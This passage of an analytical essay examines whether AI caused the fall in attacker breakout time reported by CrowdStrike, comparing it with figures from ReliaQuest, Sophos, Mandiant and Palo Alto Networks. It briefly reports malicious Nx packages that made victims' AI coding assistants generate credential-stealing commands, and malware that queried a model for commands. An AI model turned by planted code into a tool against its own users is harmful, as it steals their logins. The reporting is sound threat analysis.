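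The report promotes CrowdStrike's own services for rapid detection and response. It warns that "reactive defense is no longer enough" when attacks take minutes or seconds, and recommends giving security analysts specialised AI agents. Eight pages on CrowdStrike's products and services follow the recommendations. These include AI agents and Falcon Complete, a service in which the company's own experts detect and remove intruders "at machine speed". In a 2024 post promoting Falcon Complete, CrowdStrike cited the record at the time, just over two minutes, to argue that "every minute counts".

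*A tale of two cybers* (2020), a study of public threat reports by security companies and independent research centres, found that commercial reporting neglects attacks on civil society groups, which cannot afford expensive protection. It concluded that such reporting "functions as much as advertising as intelligence". The finding does not concern how accurately companies time intrusions, but breakout time has a similar limitation. CrowdStrike can time intruders only where it has data, mostly in the networks of organisations that pay for its products, and intruders may move at a different speed elsewhere.

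*The Age of DDoScovery*, a 2024 study of 24 reports from 22 companies that sell protection against denial-of-service attacks, comes closer to the problem with the 29-minute figure. These attacks flood a website or network with traffic. The reports were typically vague and did not make clear how the companies had analysed their data. They tended to be less clear when the data pointed to a less severe threat. CrowdStrike's "remains under 2 hours" infographic for 2021, when criminals slowed down a little, is a similar case. But the company openly published the much longer averages for 2018 and 2019, which did not make intruders look faster.

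Outsiders have to take CrowdStrike's timings on trust. The company attributes the report to "proprietary threat intelligence", and the report has no methods section.

Public records are too sparse to fill the gap. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026), a study of mandatory incident reporting in Britain, cites an estimate that only about 3% of cyber incidents become public, with a bias towards certain industries, company sizes and types of incident. Few public accounts are likely to record to the minute when an intruder reached a second machine. CrowdStrike could make its average much easier to judge by publishing the number of breakouts it timed each year, their median and the range that covers the middle half. None of these figures would identify a customer.

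## What part the report gives AI in the speed-up

In its press release, CrowdStrike linked the fall in breakout time to AI, but the report's page on breakout time does not mention AI.

### Strong claims and careful ones

In the press release, CrowdStrike wrote that the average fell to 29 minutes "as AI accelerated attacks". Here "as" could mean "because" or "while", but most readers will probably take it to mean "because", since the release's title includes "AI Accelerates Adversaries".

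In the report's foreword, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, wrote that AI had sped up phishing and automated reconnaissance, "shortening the time from initial access to impact". That period includes the breakout, but also everything the intruder does afterwards, such as finding and encrypting data. In the press release, Adam Meyers said AI is "compressing the time between intent and execution", which is even less specific to breakout time. Intent comes before the break-in, so AI could save an intruder weeks of preparation without shortening the breakout.

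CrowdStrike is more careful in the report's chapter on AI than in the press release. It says AI has accelerated existing methods of attack, but "primarily enhances established tactics, techniques, and procedures". A few intruders had run operations through AI agents with little human oversight, though evidently not at scale. This doesn't contradict the press release, because AI could help intruders carry out familiar techniques faster. But the chapter doesn't measure how much time AI saved, in breakouts or anywhere else.

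A CrowdStrike blog post published the same day gives the 29-minute average in one paragraph and the AI findings in the next, without connecting them. The notes for CrowdStrike's podcast, *Speed, Stealth, and AI* (2026), follow the words "AI isn't the only factor" with a list that starts with the shorter breakout time. The press release also garbled the 42% rise in zero-day exploitation, so its line about AI may be loose wording rather than a finding by CrowdStrike's analysts.

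Much of the news coverage followed the press release or went beyond it. The trade site it-daily, in *CrowdStrike: Attackers breach networks in under 30 minutes*, called attackers' use of AI "the primary driver". TechRadar's *‘This is an AI arms race’* cited CrowdStrike as saying that hackers reach these speeds by using generative AI. Security Today's *AI Arms Race Accelerates as Cyber Breakout Times Drop to Seconds* (2026) said that breakout times had plummeted "as adversaries weaponize AI". None of these articles offers evidence beyond CrowdStrike's own. It-daily and TechRadar also repeated the mistaken 42%. TechRadar added that AI now plays a pivotal role in zero-day exploitation, a claim that is not in the press release.

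### What the 89% counts

Those who attribute the speed-up to AI usually cite a figure of 89%. In the headline of its press release, CrowdStrike says that "AI-enabled attacks" rose by that much in 2025. In the report, it describes the figure as the increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", its label for groups known to use AI somewhere in their operations. An attack by such a group may not involve AI. Cybersecurity Dive gave the figure a third meaning, reporting that criminal and state groups had increased their use of AI by about 90%.

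A chart in the AI chapter suggests that CrowdStrike counts all of a group's incidents. It compares the number of incidents in 2024 and 2025 for PUNK SPIDER, RENAISSANCE SPIDER, FANCY BEAR and FAMOUS CHOLLIMA. From smallest to largest, the increases are 16%, 88%, 109% and 134%. The 134% matches the increase in PUNK SPIDER's total intrusions, and the 109% fits FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, whose overall activity more than doubled.

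CrowdStrike does not explain the chart, but it probably counts everything each group did, whether or not AI was involved. It seems unlikely that PUNK SPIDER instead used AI in every intrusion in both years, or that its AI-assisted intrusions grew at exactly the same rate as the rest.

If CrowdStrike calculated the 89% in the same way, the figure is weak evidence of how much AI these groups used. Suppose a group carries out 100 attacks in one year and 189 in the next, and uses an AI-written script in five of them. Its attacks have increased by 89%, and all 189 count as attacks by an AI-enabled adversary.

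The choice of groups may also inflate the figure. Analysts are more likely to find traces of AI in the work of a busy group, because they have more intrusions to examine. If CrowdStrike labelled the groups based on what it saw in 2025 and then looked back at their 2024 totals, it would tend to pick groups that had grown. CrowdStrike gives no matching figure for groups with no known AI use, so readers can't tell whether AI users grew unusually fast.

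Even a perfect count of AI-assisted attacks would measure volume rather than speed. A group can double its attacks by recruiting more people, without making its breakouts any faster. The 29-minute average also covers only criminals, so two of the four groups in the chart can't have affected it, because FANCY BEAR works for Russia and FAMOUS CHOLLIMA for North Korea.

In December 2026 Kurtz gave a figure that does seem to count individual attacks, saying that almost half of those CrowdStrike tracks were AI-assisted (Thoelcke, 2026, *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*). The share in 2025 was presumably lower, since AI agents were not yet in use at scale.

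### Where AI entered the attacks

AI shortens a breakout directly only if it saves the intruder time between initial access and the first lateral movement. Most of the uses of AI that CrowdStrike documented for 2025 occurred outside that interval or in intrusions that the average excludes.

| Use of AI | Group | Stage of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a lure into Ukrainian | RENAISSANCE SPIDER (criminal) | Before initial access |
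| Helping to create files that deliver malware | BLIND SPIDER and ODYSSEY SPIDER (criminal) | Before initial access |
| Inventing job applicants | FAMOUS CHOLLIMA (North Korea) | Before initial access |
| Extracting passwords from backup software | PUNK SPIDER (criminal) | After initial access, possibly after breakout |
| Stopping databases and destroying evidence | PUNK SPIDER (criminal) | After initial access, probably late |
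| Exploring a machine and collecting documents (LAMEHUG) | FANCY BEAR (Russia) | After initial access |
| Turning victims' own AI tools against them | Unidentified | After initial access, automated |

A better translation may persuade more people to run a malicious file, but breakout time starts only once someone has run it. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's use of AI has even less to do with breakout time. The group uses AI-generated personas to get its members hired and AI coding assistants to do their jobs, and an employee with a company login may never need to break out.

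The best example of AI doing part of a breakout is PUNK SPIDER's use of scripts generated by Google's Gemini to take credentials from the databases of Veeam, a backup program. Backup software needs access to many of an organisation's machines, so an intruder can use the passwords it stores to get into them. But backup software often runs on its own server, and if PUNK SPIDER had to move to that server first, it had already broken out before it ran the scripts. CrowdStrike does not give the order of events.

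The group also ran scripts, probably written with the Chinese model DeepSeek, that stopped database services and destroyed forensic evidence. Ransomware groups usually stop databases shortly before encrypting them, well after the breakout. CrowdStrike judges that such scripts can significantly improve how groups carry out essential tasks without fundamentally changing their methods.

In mid-2025, FANCY BEAR sent a malicious program called LAMEHUG to Ukrainian government targets. The program contained written requests, which it sent over the internet to Qwen, a Chinese AI model. Qwen returned the commands to run on the victim's computer, which malware normally contains itself. The commands were for gathering information about the computer and its network and for copying documents.

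CrowdStrike found that LAMEHUG was not meaningfully more effective or sophisticated than traditional malware. It used AI to help gather information about a network, which is part of most breakouts and so might be a way for AI to shorten them. But its requests to the model were simple and fixed, and FANCY BEAR had set the model to give predictable answers, so a programmer could have written the commands into the malware instead. CrowdStrike concluded that the group was experimenting rather than relying on AI for "stealth, speed, or scale". The press release nevertheless lists LAMEHUG under a heading in which AI use "accelerates".

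The attack on victims' own AI tools took place in August 2025, when an unidentified intruder published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, in a public code library. On a developer's computer, the code used AI assistants such as Claude or Gemini to generate commands that stole logins and cryptocurrency. It ran on systems at more than 90 CrowdStrike customers. Nobody was typing commands during these thefts, so they probably don't count towards the average breakout time. The stolen logins could have made later intrusions faster, though CrowdStrike reports no such case.

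Evidence from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, shows a similar pattern in where intruders use AI. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, but only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it for lateral movement. Fewer than 12 had used it with remote-access services such as remote desktop, which intruders often use for the last step of a breakout.

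AI's influence could exceed the 6.5%, because a tool prepared in advance can still save time during the breakout. An intruder who used Claude to write a password-stealing script a week earlier would count as developing a tool. The sample also covers only one company's models, includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, and counts accounts rather than intrusions.

Use of AI inside networks grew during the year. In the second six months, Guru and colleagues saw more searching for user accounts on compromised systems and less phishing. The share of accounts that they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%, though they thought better detection may explain part of the rise. These are roughly the early signs one would expect if AI was starting to shorten breakouts.

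### The case for an AI effect

Intruders spend much of a breakout working out what to do next. They read unfamiliar output, look up a command, find that it fails on the target's version of Windows and try another. An AI assistant can help with all of this in seconds. CrowdStrike says intruders used AI to troubleshoot their techniques in 2025. Saving even five minutes matters when the average breakout takes 29.

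CrowdStrike thinks it highly likely that moderately resourced groups such as PUNK SPIDER benefit the most from AI. This is probably right, since experts already know most of the commands and beginners often miss the AI's mistakes. PUNK SPIDER was also so active that any time it saved would have lowered the average breakout time considerably.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied AI use in the cybercrime underground, drawing on a collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages. They found that AI had caused little disruption. People who could already program used it in place of cheat sheets, error checking and copied code, while beginners benefited little from it and did better with ready-made scripts.

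This finding counts against the foreword's claim that AI "elevated less sophisticated threat actors", and people usually take it as a reason to play down AI's role. But AI used as a faster cheat sheet could still take a few minutes off a breakout. The study also leaves out organised crime groups and states, so it provides little evidence about the groups that carry out most large ransomware attacks.

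There is better evidence that AI helps people get further into a network. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers matched 40 participants in pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI coding assistant. Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network, most of which could not be reached directly from outside.

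Participants with AI found more real weaknesses and reached more machines than those without it, and more of these participants found weaknesses on internal machines. But the best individual score went to someone without AI. When Yu and colleagues let the same AI system work alone, it did not gain a foothold on any internal machine, so the advantage came from people and AI working together.

The experiment supports the idea that AI makes human intruders more effective, but it can't show how much faster they were in 2025. Participants used a 2026 model, and the study measured what they achieved in eight hours, not how quickly they reached a second machine.

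Some in the security industry go further. The security company ReliaQuest attributes faster intrusions to automation and AI, and reports that 80% of ransomware groups use one or both, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes*. Criminals have automated parts of their work for decades, so a figure that combines the two doesn't measure how much AI added. An opinion piece in SC Media attributes the 27-second breakout to better tools made possible by AI. That may be right, but CrowdStrike has not said which tools the intruder used, and Kurtz later described the case as "human speed with better tools", according to *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026).

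AI alone could have cut the average criminal breakout time from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 in 2025 if half of the 2025 breakouts were AI-assisted and averaged 10 minutes, while the rest still averaged 48. If less than about 40% were AI-assisted, AI alone could not have caused the whole drop, even if those breakouts were instant.

This assumes that the AI-assisted intruders would otherwise have taken as long as everyone else. If AI mainly helped slow groups, a smaller share of AI-assisted breakouts would be enough to explain the fall in average breakout time. But AI is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because it probably assisted less than half of breakouts in 2025, and an intruder who writes a script with a chatbot still has to explore the network and find a login.

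AI could more easily explain part of the speed-up than all of it. If AI assisted 30% of breakouts and saved 10 minutes on each, the average would fall by 3 minutes. The 2025 average was about 9 minutes below the earlier trend, so an effect of that size would explain about a third of the unexpected drop.

### Other reasons breakouts got shorter

On the day the report came out, CyberScoop published an interview with Meyers that attributed the faster attacks to social engineering, in which attackers deceived employees to reach highly privileged systems sooner. Meyers said attackers were also getting in through gaps between cloud services, login systems and unmanaged devices. AI came up only in a prediction that attackers would use it to find and exploit many more zero-day vulnerabilities within three to nine months.

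An intruder who deceives an employee can get descriptions of the network as well as a working login. After SCATTERED SPIDER persuaded a help desk to reset a password in the mid-2025 incident, it searched the victim's documents for such descriptions. BLOCKADE SPIDER ran a similar search at another organisation using an information security employee's account, and CrowdStrike says the results guided its lateral movement. An intruder who has these documents needs to do much less exploring, whether or not it uses AI.

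These cases show how such methods could save time, but they don't show that the methods lowered the average. CrowdStrike gives no breakout time for the BLOCKADE SPIDER intrusion, and SCATTERED SPIDER's was not especially fast.

Unmanaged devices could also lower the average. An intruder on a machine without a sensor is less likely to trigger an alarm, so they can work quickly without worrying about hiding. If more intrusions began on such devices in 2025, the average could also have fallen because timing started late, even if intruders were no faster.

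Quicker handovers between criminals may have had a larger effect than AI. In *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates breaches, reports that the median time between one group breaking in and passing the access to another fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's preferred malware or a hidden connection during the original break-in. The share of ransomware attacks that began with an earlier compromise doubled from 15% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

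These waits count towards breakout time if CrowdStrike starts the clock when the first group gets in. In that case, if 4% of the breakouts in 2024 included an eight-hour wait and none did in 2025, the average would drop by 19 minutes, which is the entire fall between those years. This is only an illustration, because Mandiant's two medians don't show how much of the change came after 2024.

Kutscher writes that attackers are using AI to speed up their work, but that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". Mandiant attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. AI could still have made some of those intrusions faster, since Mandiant's conclusion is about why they succeeded.

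Staff at Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research and incident response team, take a similar position in *AI, Automation and Attacks*. The article calls AI a "force multiplier" that speeds up attacks. Andy Piazza, who runs Unit 42's threat intelligence, nevertheless thinks that AI-enabled campaigns look bigger in the media than they are in practice. Piazza's colleague Richard Emerson puts more weight on AI and describes an extortion attack in which an AI agent managed several stages. Both agree that AI has not introduced fundamentally new ways of breaking in.

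Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which used Anthropic's data, found that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions it examined involved uncommon techniques, according to TechTarget. This fits CrowdStrike's statement that AI mainly enhances existing methods, but it doesn't show whether AI makes intrusions faster. AI could still help intruders carry out common techniques more quickly.

The history of breakout times is also evidence against AI as the main cause. Most of the decline since 2018 came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and the likely causes of that decline, such as stolen passwords and the division of work among criminals, were still present in 2025. A change in the mix of attacker groups may also have contributed.

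AI may have contributed to some of these other causes. CrowdStrike says AI is making social engineering more credible and easier to do at scale, and a convincing AI-written message can help a criminal steal the password that later makes a breakout quick. In that case, AI would lower the average even though the intruder did not use it during the breakout. But CrowdStrike does not mention AI in its accounts of SCATTERED SPIDER's help-desk calls, so at least some of the deception seems to have worked without it.

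### Data that would separate the causes

CrowdStrike could test several of these explanations with records it probably already has. Average breakout times for 2024 and 2025, broken down by group and by method of entry, would show how much of the fall came from a change in the mix of groups and methods. For purchased access, CrowdStrike would also need to say whether it measures breakout time from the seller's entry or the buyer's.

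CrowdStrike could also divide each breakout into stages, since the timeline of the law firm intrusion shows that it can sometimes record an intruder's actions to the second. If stolen logins caused the fall in breakout time, the time spent looking for credentials should have shrunk or disappeared. If AI was helping intruders write and fix commands, they should have made fewer errors and recovered from them more quickly, even when they still had to find a password.

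The most direct test would compare the change in breakout times among groups that took up AI in 2025 with the change among groups that did not. If AI was responsible, the groups that took it up should have sped up more. But a criminal who asks a chatbot for help on their own computer leaves no trace of it in the victim's network, so some of the supposed non-users would be using AI too. Groups that adopt new tools early may also have been improving anyway.

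AI companies can see requests to their models that CrowdStrike can't. If Anthropic or another provider matched the times of an intruder's requests with a victim's records, investigators could tell whether the intruder consulted a model during the breakout and what they did with the answer. This would work only for models the provider runs itself, not for ones that criminals download and run on their own machines.

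An experiment avoids the problem of hidden AI use because the researchers decide who gets the AI. A repeat of the study by Yu and colleagues could record when each participant first reached a second machine. Its results would apply to 2025 only if it used the AI models that criminals had then.

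## What other firms measured for the same year

ReliaQuest, an American company that monitors the networks of more than 1,000 customers, also measured a drop in average breakout time, from 48 minutes in 2024 to 34 in 2025. Other security firms time different stages of an intrusion. They found that intruders went after one key system much sooner in 2025, but that the typical data theft took about as long as before.

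### ReliaQuest's 34 minutes

ReliaQuest's *2026 Annual Cyber Threat Report* defines breakout time as "the interval between initial compromise and lateral movement", which matches CrowdStrike's definition. ReliaQuest's average fell by 29% to 34 minutes, while CrowdStrike's fell by 40% to 29 minutes. ReliaQuest investigated thousands of incidents in 2025, but in its summary it doesn't specify how many breakouts it timed, whether "average" means the mean, or whether the figure includes state groups.

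ReliaQuest's average varied a lot within the year. It was only 18 minutes for June to August 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attacker Breakout Time Falls to 18 Minutes*. If those three months accounted for a quarter of the year's breakouts, the other nine months averaged about 39 minutes. Without June to August, the drop from 2024 would then have been about 9 minutes instead of 14.

CrowdStrike and ReliaQuest both put the average breakout time for 2024 at 48 minutes. The match is probably a coincidence, because ReliaQuest announced a 22% fall in breakout time in January 2025, a month before CrowdStrike published its figure. But a 22% fall to 48 minutes implies an average of about 62 minutes for 2023, which CrowdStrike had already published for that year. ReliaQuest may have used CrowdStrike's number as its starting point. If so, the two firms' data are independent only from 2024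 onwards.

ReliaQuest's fastest breakout fell from 27 minutes in 2024 to 4 minutes in 2025. The 2024 figure is surprisingly long given an average of 48 minutes. In the early 2020s, CrowdStrike found that 30% to 44% of criminal breakouts took less than half an hour, even though its average was far longer. If three in ten breakouts take less than 27 minutes, a firm that times ten has only a 3% chance of seeing none that fast. So ReliaQuest probably timed very few breakouts in 2024, or left out the quickest kinds of attack. If it timed very few, a handful of unusual cases could have moved the 2024 average by many minutes, and timing more in 2025 could explain part of the new record.

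The same caution applies to ReliaQuest's fastest data theft, which went from 4 hours 29 minutes to 6 minutes.

### Sooner to the directory server, no sooner to the data

Sophos, a British security company, measures how long intruders take to go after Active Directory, the Windows system that holds an organisation's accounts and controls what each can open. An intruder who takes it over can log in almost anywhere. The median time fell from 11 hours in 2024 to 3.4 hours in the year to October 2025, according to Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026).

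Sophos's measure, the time until an intruder first tries to access Active Directory, is the closest of the other firms' measures to breakout time, because Active Directory normally runs on a different machine from the one the intruder controls first. The two can still differ because the first attempt may fail, and many intruders move to other machines before they try.

The time Sophos measured fell by about 70%, but Sophos describes this as a 70% increase in speed. Calculated the way CrowdStrike calculated its 65%, the increase would be about 225%.

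A fall this large is unlikely to be noise, though part of it may come from a change in the mix of cases. Sophos combines emergency clients, who call for help during or after an attack, with customers whose networks it already monitors. Monitored customers supplied 69% of the 661 cases in the 2026 report. The ransomware shares in Sophos' *It takes two* (2025) imply almost exactly the same proportion among the 413 cases from 2024, so a shift between the two groups doesn't explain the fall. But Sophos also added emergency cases from Secureworks, which it bought in February 2025, and began selling investigations by the hour, which brought in smaller incidents.

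Although intruders reached Active Directory almost eight hours sooner, there is no sign that they also stole data sooner. Sophos puts the median time from the start of an attack to exfiltration at 73 hours in 2024 and 79 hours in 2025. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the 2024 figure covers only ransomware, data theft and extortion (Sophos, 2025), while the 2025 figure covers all types of attack.

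Palo Alto Networks' incident response team, Unit 42, investigates breaches for organisations that call it in. The company headlined its announcement of the team's findings "Attacks Now 4x Faster". The *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) supports that claim with a figure of 72 minutes from initial access to exfiltration "in the fastest cases".

The 72-minute figure is the first quartile for 2025, meaning that a quarter of intrusions were at least that fast. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) puts the first quartile for 2024 at 285 minutes. But 19% of cases already took less than an hour in 2024, and 22% did in 2025. The share that took less than 72 minutes was therefore at least 19% in 2024 and about 25% in 2025. An increase of at most about six percentage points was enough to shorten the first quartile by about three quarters.

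Palo Alto Networks gives a median of two days for the latest cases, the same figure it gave for 2024. However, it has not defined the 2024 figure consistently. *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* uses the abbreviation MTTE for the mean rather than the median. A few very slow thefts would raise the mean above the median. If the 2024 figure was a mean, the median that year was probably under two days, which would mean the typical theft has become slower.

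The periods don't match exactly either. Unit 42 drew its latest cases from October 2024 to September 2025, so its figures for "calendar year 2025" can cover at most nine months.

Sophos gives a sensible reason why data theft might not get faster even when breakouts do. Copying a large amount of data takes time, however skilled the intruder is, and someone usually has to decide what to take. Many intruders also wait for the victim's staff to go home, so reaching the right server a few hours earlier may not make the theft happen any sooner. In Sophos' 2025 cases, 79% of data theft and 88% of ransomware deployment happened outside local business hours.

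These results undercut the claim in the foreword of CrowdStrike's report that AI was shortening the time from initial access to impact. Sophos found that intruders completed the early steps faster, and Palo Alto Networks found that the fastest data thefts took less time, but neither found that the typical intruder stole data any sooner.

### Mandiant's 22 seconds

Mandiant's 22-second figure is the median time one criminal group takes to hand its access to another. It is easily mistaken for a breakout time, especially because it is so close to CrowdStrike's 27-second record, which comes from a single intrusion.

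A hand-off can happen without anyone reaching a second machine. For example, an employee may run the first group's malicious file, which immediately downloads the second group's malware onto the same computer. The second group then has access but may not use it for hours or days. The 22-second hand-off time doesn't measure when the second group starts work, so it isn't enough to support Google Cloud's (2026) argument that checking alerts at human speed is obsolete.

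Mandiant found a hand-off in 9% of its 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Half of the 2025 hand-offs took 22 seconds or less, so hand-offs that fast occurred in only about one investigation in twenty. The median hand-off time has fallen steadily since 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026: Initial Access Handoff Shrinks From Hours to 22 Seconds*, so only part of the drop from more than eight hours can have happened in 2025.

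Mandiant's best-known measure, the median time before victims discover an intrusion (dwell time), rose from 11 days to 14. Mandiant attributes this largely to espionage and to North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers, both of which depend on staying unnoticed. Some intruders also hid in devices at the edge of the network, such as firewalls, which often lack monitoring software. The median could rise even if criminals became faster, as long as long-running espionage made up a larger share of the cases.

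### Why the figures run from seconds to days

The table covers measures for which a firm has published a typical time rather than a record. Each measure starts when the intruder gets in.

| Firm | Clock stops at | Whose incidents | Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReliaQuest | Lateral movement | Monitored customers | Average | 48 min | 34 min | −29% |
| Sophos | First attempt on Active Directory | Monitored customers and emergency clients | Median | 11 h | 3.4 h | −69% |
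| Palo Alto Networks | Data theft | Emergency clients | First quartile | 285 min | 72 min | −75% |
| Palo Alto Networks | Data theft | Emergency clients | Median (2024 possibly a mean) | 2 days | 2 days | None |
| Sophos | Data theft | Monitored customers and emergency clients | Median | 73 h | 79 h | +8% (fewer attack types in 2024) |
| Sophos | Detection | Monitored customers and emergency clients | Median | 2 days | 3 days | +50% |
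| Mandiant | Detection | Organisations with a breach to investigate | Median | 11 days | 14 days | +27% |
| Kutscher (Mandiant) | Hand-off to a second group | The 9% of investigations with a hand-off | Median | Over 8 h in 2022 | 22 s | – |

Much of the spread comes from firms timing different events, but their figures also differ because they draw on different cases. A company that monitors a network continuously sees intrusions that it stops within minutes. Unit 42 sees an intrusion only after the client's own security team has asked for help, so it rarely handles cases in which defenders removed the intruder from the first machine.

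A change in which victims are counted can look like a change in the speed of attackers or defenders. Sophos's reported overall median dwell time fell from four days in 2023 to two in 2024, which the company attributed largely to including monitored customers for the first time. Among emergency clients, the median for ransomware stayed at four days.

The gap persisted in 2025, when the median was two days for monitored customers and five for emergency clients. Sophos called the overall median of three days a "decrease", which is puzzling because its previous report put the median at two. The median for emergency clients did fall, from seven days to five.

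Monitoring also tends to shorten the breakout times a firm records, because defenders remove slow intruders before they can break out. Sophos' analysts, for example, isolate affected machines when a customer has authorised them to. CrowdStrike and ReliaQuest mostly watch paying customers, so they should get shorter averages than a firm that mainly handles emergencies, even if the intruders are equally quick.

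Sophos' median time to Active Directory was 3.4 hours, and its mean was probably well over that. The difference between means and medians therefore doesn't explain why Sophos' times are so much longer than CrowdStrike's.

Missing records are a problem for all of these firms. Sophos found logs missing in 47% of its cases in 2024, and in 66% of those from emergency clients. Cases in which the victim had not kept logs long enough doubled in 2025, mainly because some firewalls store them for only seven days or even 24 hours. If the log of the original break-in is gone, investigators must either leave the case out or measure from a later event. Both would make intruders look faster, because the records of slow intrusions are the most likely to have expired.

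### AI in the headlines and in the case files

ReliaQuest published its findings on the same day as CrowdStrike and made a similar claim about AI. Its press release opens by crediting the four-minute breakout to attackers who use "AI and automation tools" (ReliaQuest, 2026). The company is more careful in its report, where it writes that AI "wasn't the only accelerant". It also names phone calls to help desks and other deception that gave intruders logins with broad access from the start.

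Feminella and Keyes (2026), researchers at ReliaQuest, write in *Speed Wins When Identity Fails* that the speed "is driven by initial access", and mention AI mainly as a way to produce deceptive messages in bulk. In 47% of incidents, intruders had obtained high privileges before they entered the network, so they didn't need to gain them inside it. This could plausibly shorten breakouts, and it fits the cases in CrowdStrike's report. But Feminella and Keyes don't give separate breakout times for intruders with and without high privileges, so their explanation is untested, like the one in the press release.

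The most prominent AI example in ReliaQuest's press release is a slow attack. BoaLoader, malware whose makers used language models to write clean-looking code, was involved in nearly 20% of the incidents ReliaQuest saw in 2025. It poses as a PDF editor or a recipe app and can stay on a network for months. AI made it more convincing, but we can infer little from that about how quickly attackers reached a second machine.

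Palo Alto Networks makes the strongest claims about AI and has some of the more relevant evidence. In one ransomware case, its Unit 42 team recovered scripts that coordinated lateral movement and disabled security software across hundreds of machines. The scripts had unusually thorough comments and several templated variants, which the team considered consistent with AI-assisted writing, though careful human programmers also write comments. Such scripts could well save an intruder time, but mostly in spreading further after the first breakout.

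The company is less sure how common such use is. In one part of the report it says that attackers moved from experimentation to "routine operational use" of AI in 2025, and in another that they are "still early" in adopting it. It acknowledges that much of the activity happens on attackers' own systems, where its investigators can't see it. In later commentary, Unit 42 staff call AI-enabled campaigns "nascent" and say they have not had major impacts so far.

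Palo Alto Networks also cites an experiment in which Unit 42 used AI at every stage of a simulated ransomware attack and got from entry to data theft in 25 minutes. The company calls this a hundredfold increase in speed, roughly what you get by comparing 25 minutes with the two days that real intrusions took. But the simulation differed from those intrusions in much more than its use of AI. Real intruders have to search unfamiliar networks, and they often choose to wait. To isolate the effect of AI, the same team would have to attack the same network with and without it.

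Sam Rubin of Unit 42 has made a similar comparison for a real attack, estimating that AI let the intruder do in 10 hours what would once have taken at least 10 days, according to CyberScoop. Nobody timed the same attack without AI, so the estimate depends on Rubin's judgement of how long the work normally takes.

Rapid7 (2026), another American security company, also says that automation and AI have sharply reduced the time attackers need, but it means the time between exposure and impact. That period can start long before the break-in, when a vulnerable system first becomes reachable. AI could shorten it by helping criminals find the system sooner, even if breakout took as long as before.

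Sophos disagrees with much of this. Its incident responders found one "verified and incontrovertible" use of generative AI in the year's cases, a fake video sent over social media. The target reported it before it led to an intrusion. Sophos accepts that AI has made phishing faster and more convincing, but concludes that "enthusiasm is vastly outpacing evidence". It found that attackers mostly used the same tools as before.

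More than one attacker may have used AI, even though only one case was verified. Sophos says it is nearly impossible to prove that a phishing email came from a chatbot, and a script that an intruder wrote with AI may look like any other. Sophos does show that the time to Active Directory could fall by more than two-thirds in a year when its investigators saw no clear trace of AI inside the networks. Its scepticism deserves some extra weight because Sophos sells AI-based security products and could easily have used the opposite conclusion to promote them.

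### How much the agreement is worth

ReliaQuest's figures and Sophos' time to Active Directory both make it less likely that the fall in CrowdStrike's average came from a quirk in one company's sensors or methods. Sophos' clients are mostly small, with fewer than 1,000 employees in 84% of cases, while Unit 42 has been working with larger organisations that have more mature security. Both firms recorded faster times for some stage of an attack or part of the range, so the speed-up was probably not confined to one size of victim.

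The firms' data overlap. ReliaQuest's platform collects alerts from the security tools that customers already have, presumably including some customers' CrowdStrike tools, so the same intrusion could count toward both averages. More importantly, the firms face many of the same criminals. Akira ransomware featured in a six-minute breakout that ReliaQuest recorded in the summer of 2025. It was also the most common ransomware in Sophos' cases, with 23% of ransomware incidents, more than twice the share of the next brand. CrowdStrike calls the group behind Akira PUNK SPIDER and reported that its intrusions more than doubled that year. If the criminals who use Akira are faster than most, their activity could have lowered the times at all three companies even if nobody else had sped up.

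The companies also have similar reasons to emphasise speed. ReliaQuest's press release compares the four-minute breakout with the four minutes that customers using its AI take on average to contain a threat, and with 16 hours for manual work. A year earlier, ReliaQuest had put containment without automation at 6.3 hours. The increase is probably due to a considerable change in the customers or incidents behind ReliaQuest's figures, rather than to security teams becoming two and a half times slower in a year. Such a change could have affected its breakout times as well.

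Commercial interest can influence which result a company puts in the headline, even when every number is accurate. Palo Alto Networks headlined the first quartile of time to data theft, which was four times shorter. It could instead have headlined the share under an hour, which rose by three percentage points, or the median, which stayed at two days. If firms each measure several stages and promote the one that changed most, they will tend to agree in their headlines that attacks are getting faster.

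Sophos and Palo Alto Networks both published times for data theft that did not support a general speed-up. These results are useful because they are less dramatic than a security company might want for its marketing. Mandiant's longer dwell time is weaker evidence, because a company that sells detection can use slow, hidden intruders in its marketing as easily as fast ones.

Sophos has also published redacted case data for both years on GitHub, so outsiders can check some of its findings. For example, they could try to recalculate the 2025 time to data theft using only the three types of attack that Sophos counted in 2024, to find out whether theft really became slower.

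## AI agents in 2026 and the claim that breakout time is over

In February 2026, Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that the fastest attacks would eventually take seconds, or even milliseconds. Six months later, the company's chief executive, George Kurtz, told customers that breakout time was over. Between the two statements, more intruders had begun to use AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions with little or no human direction.

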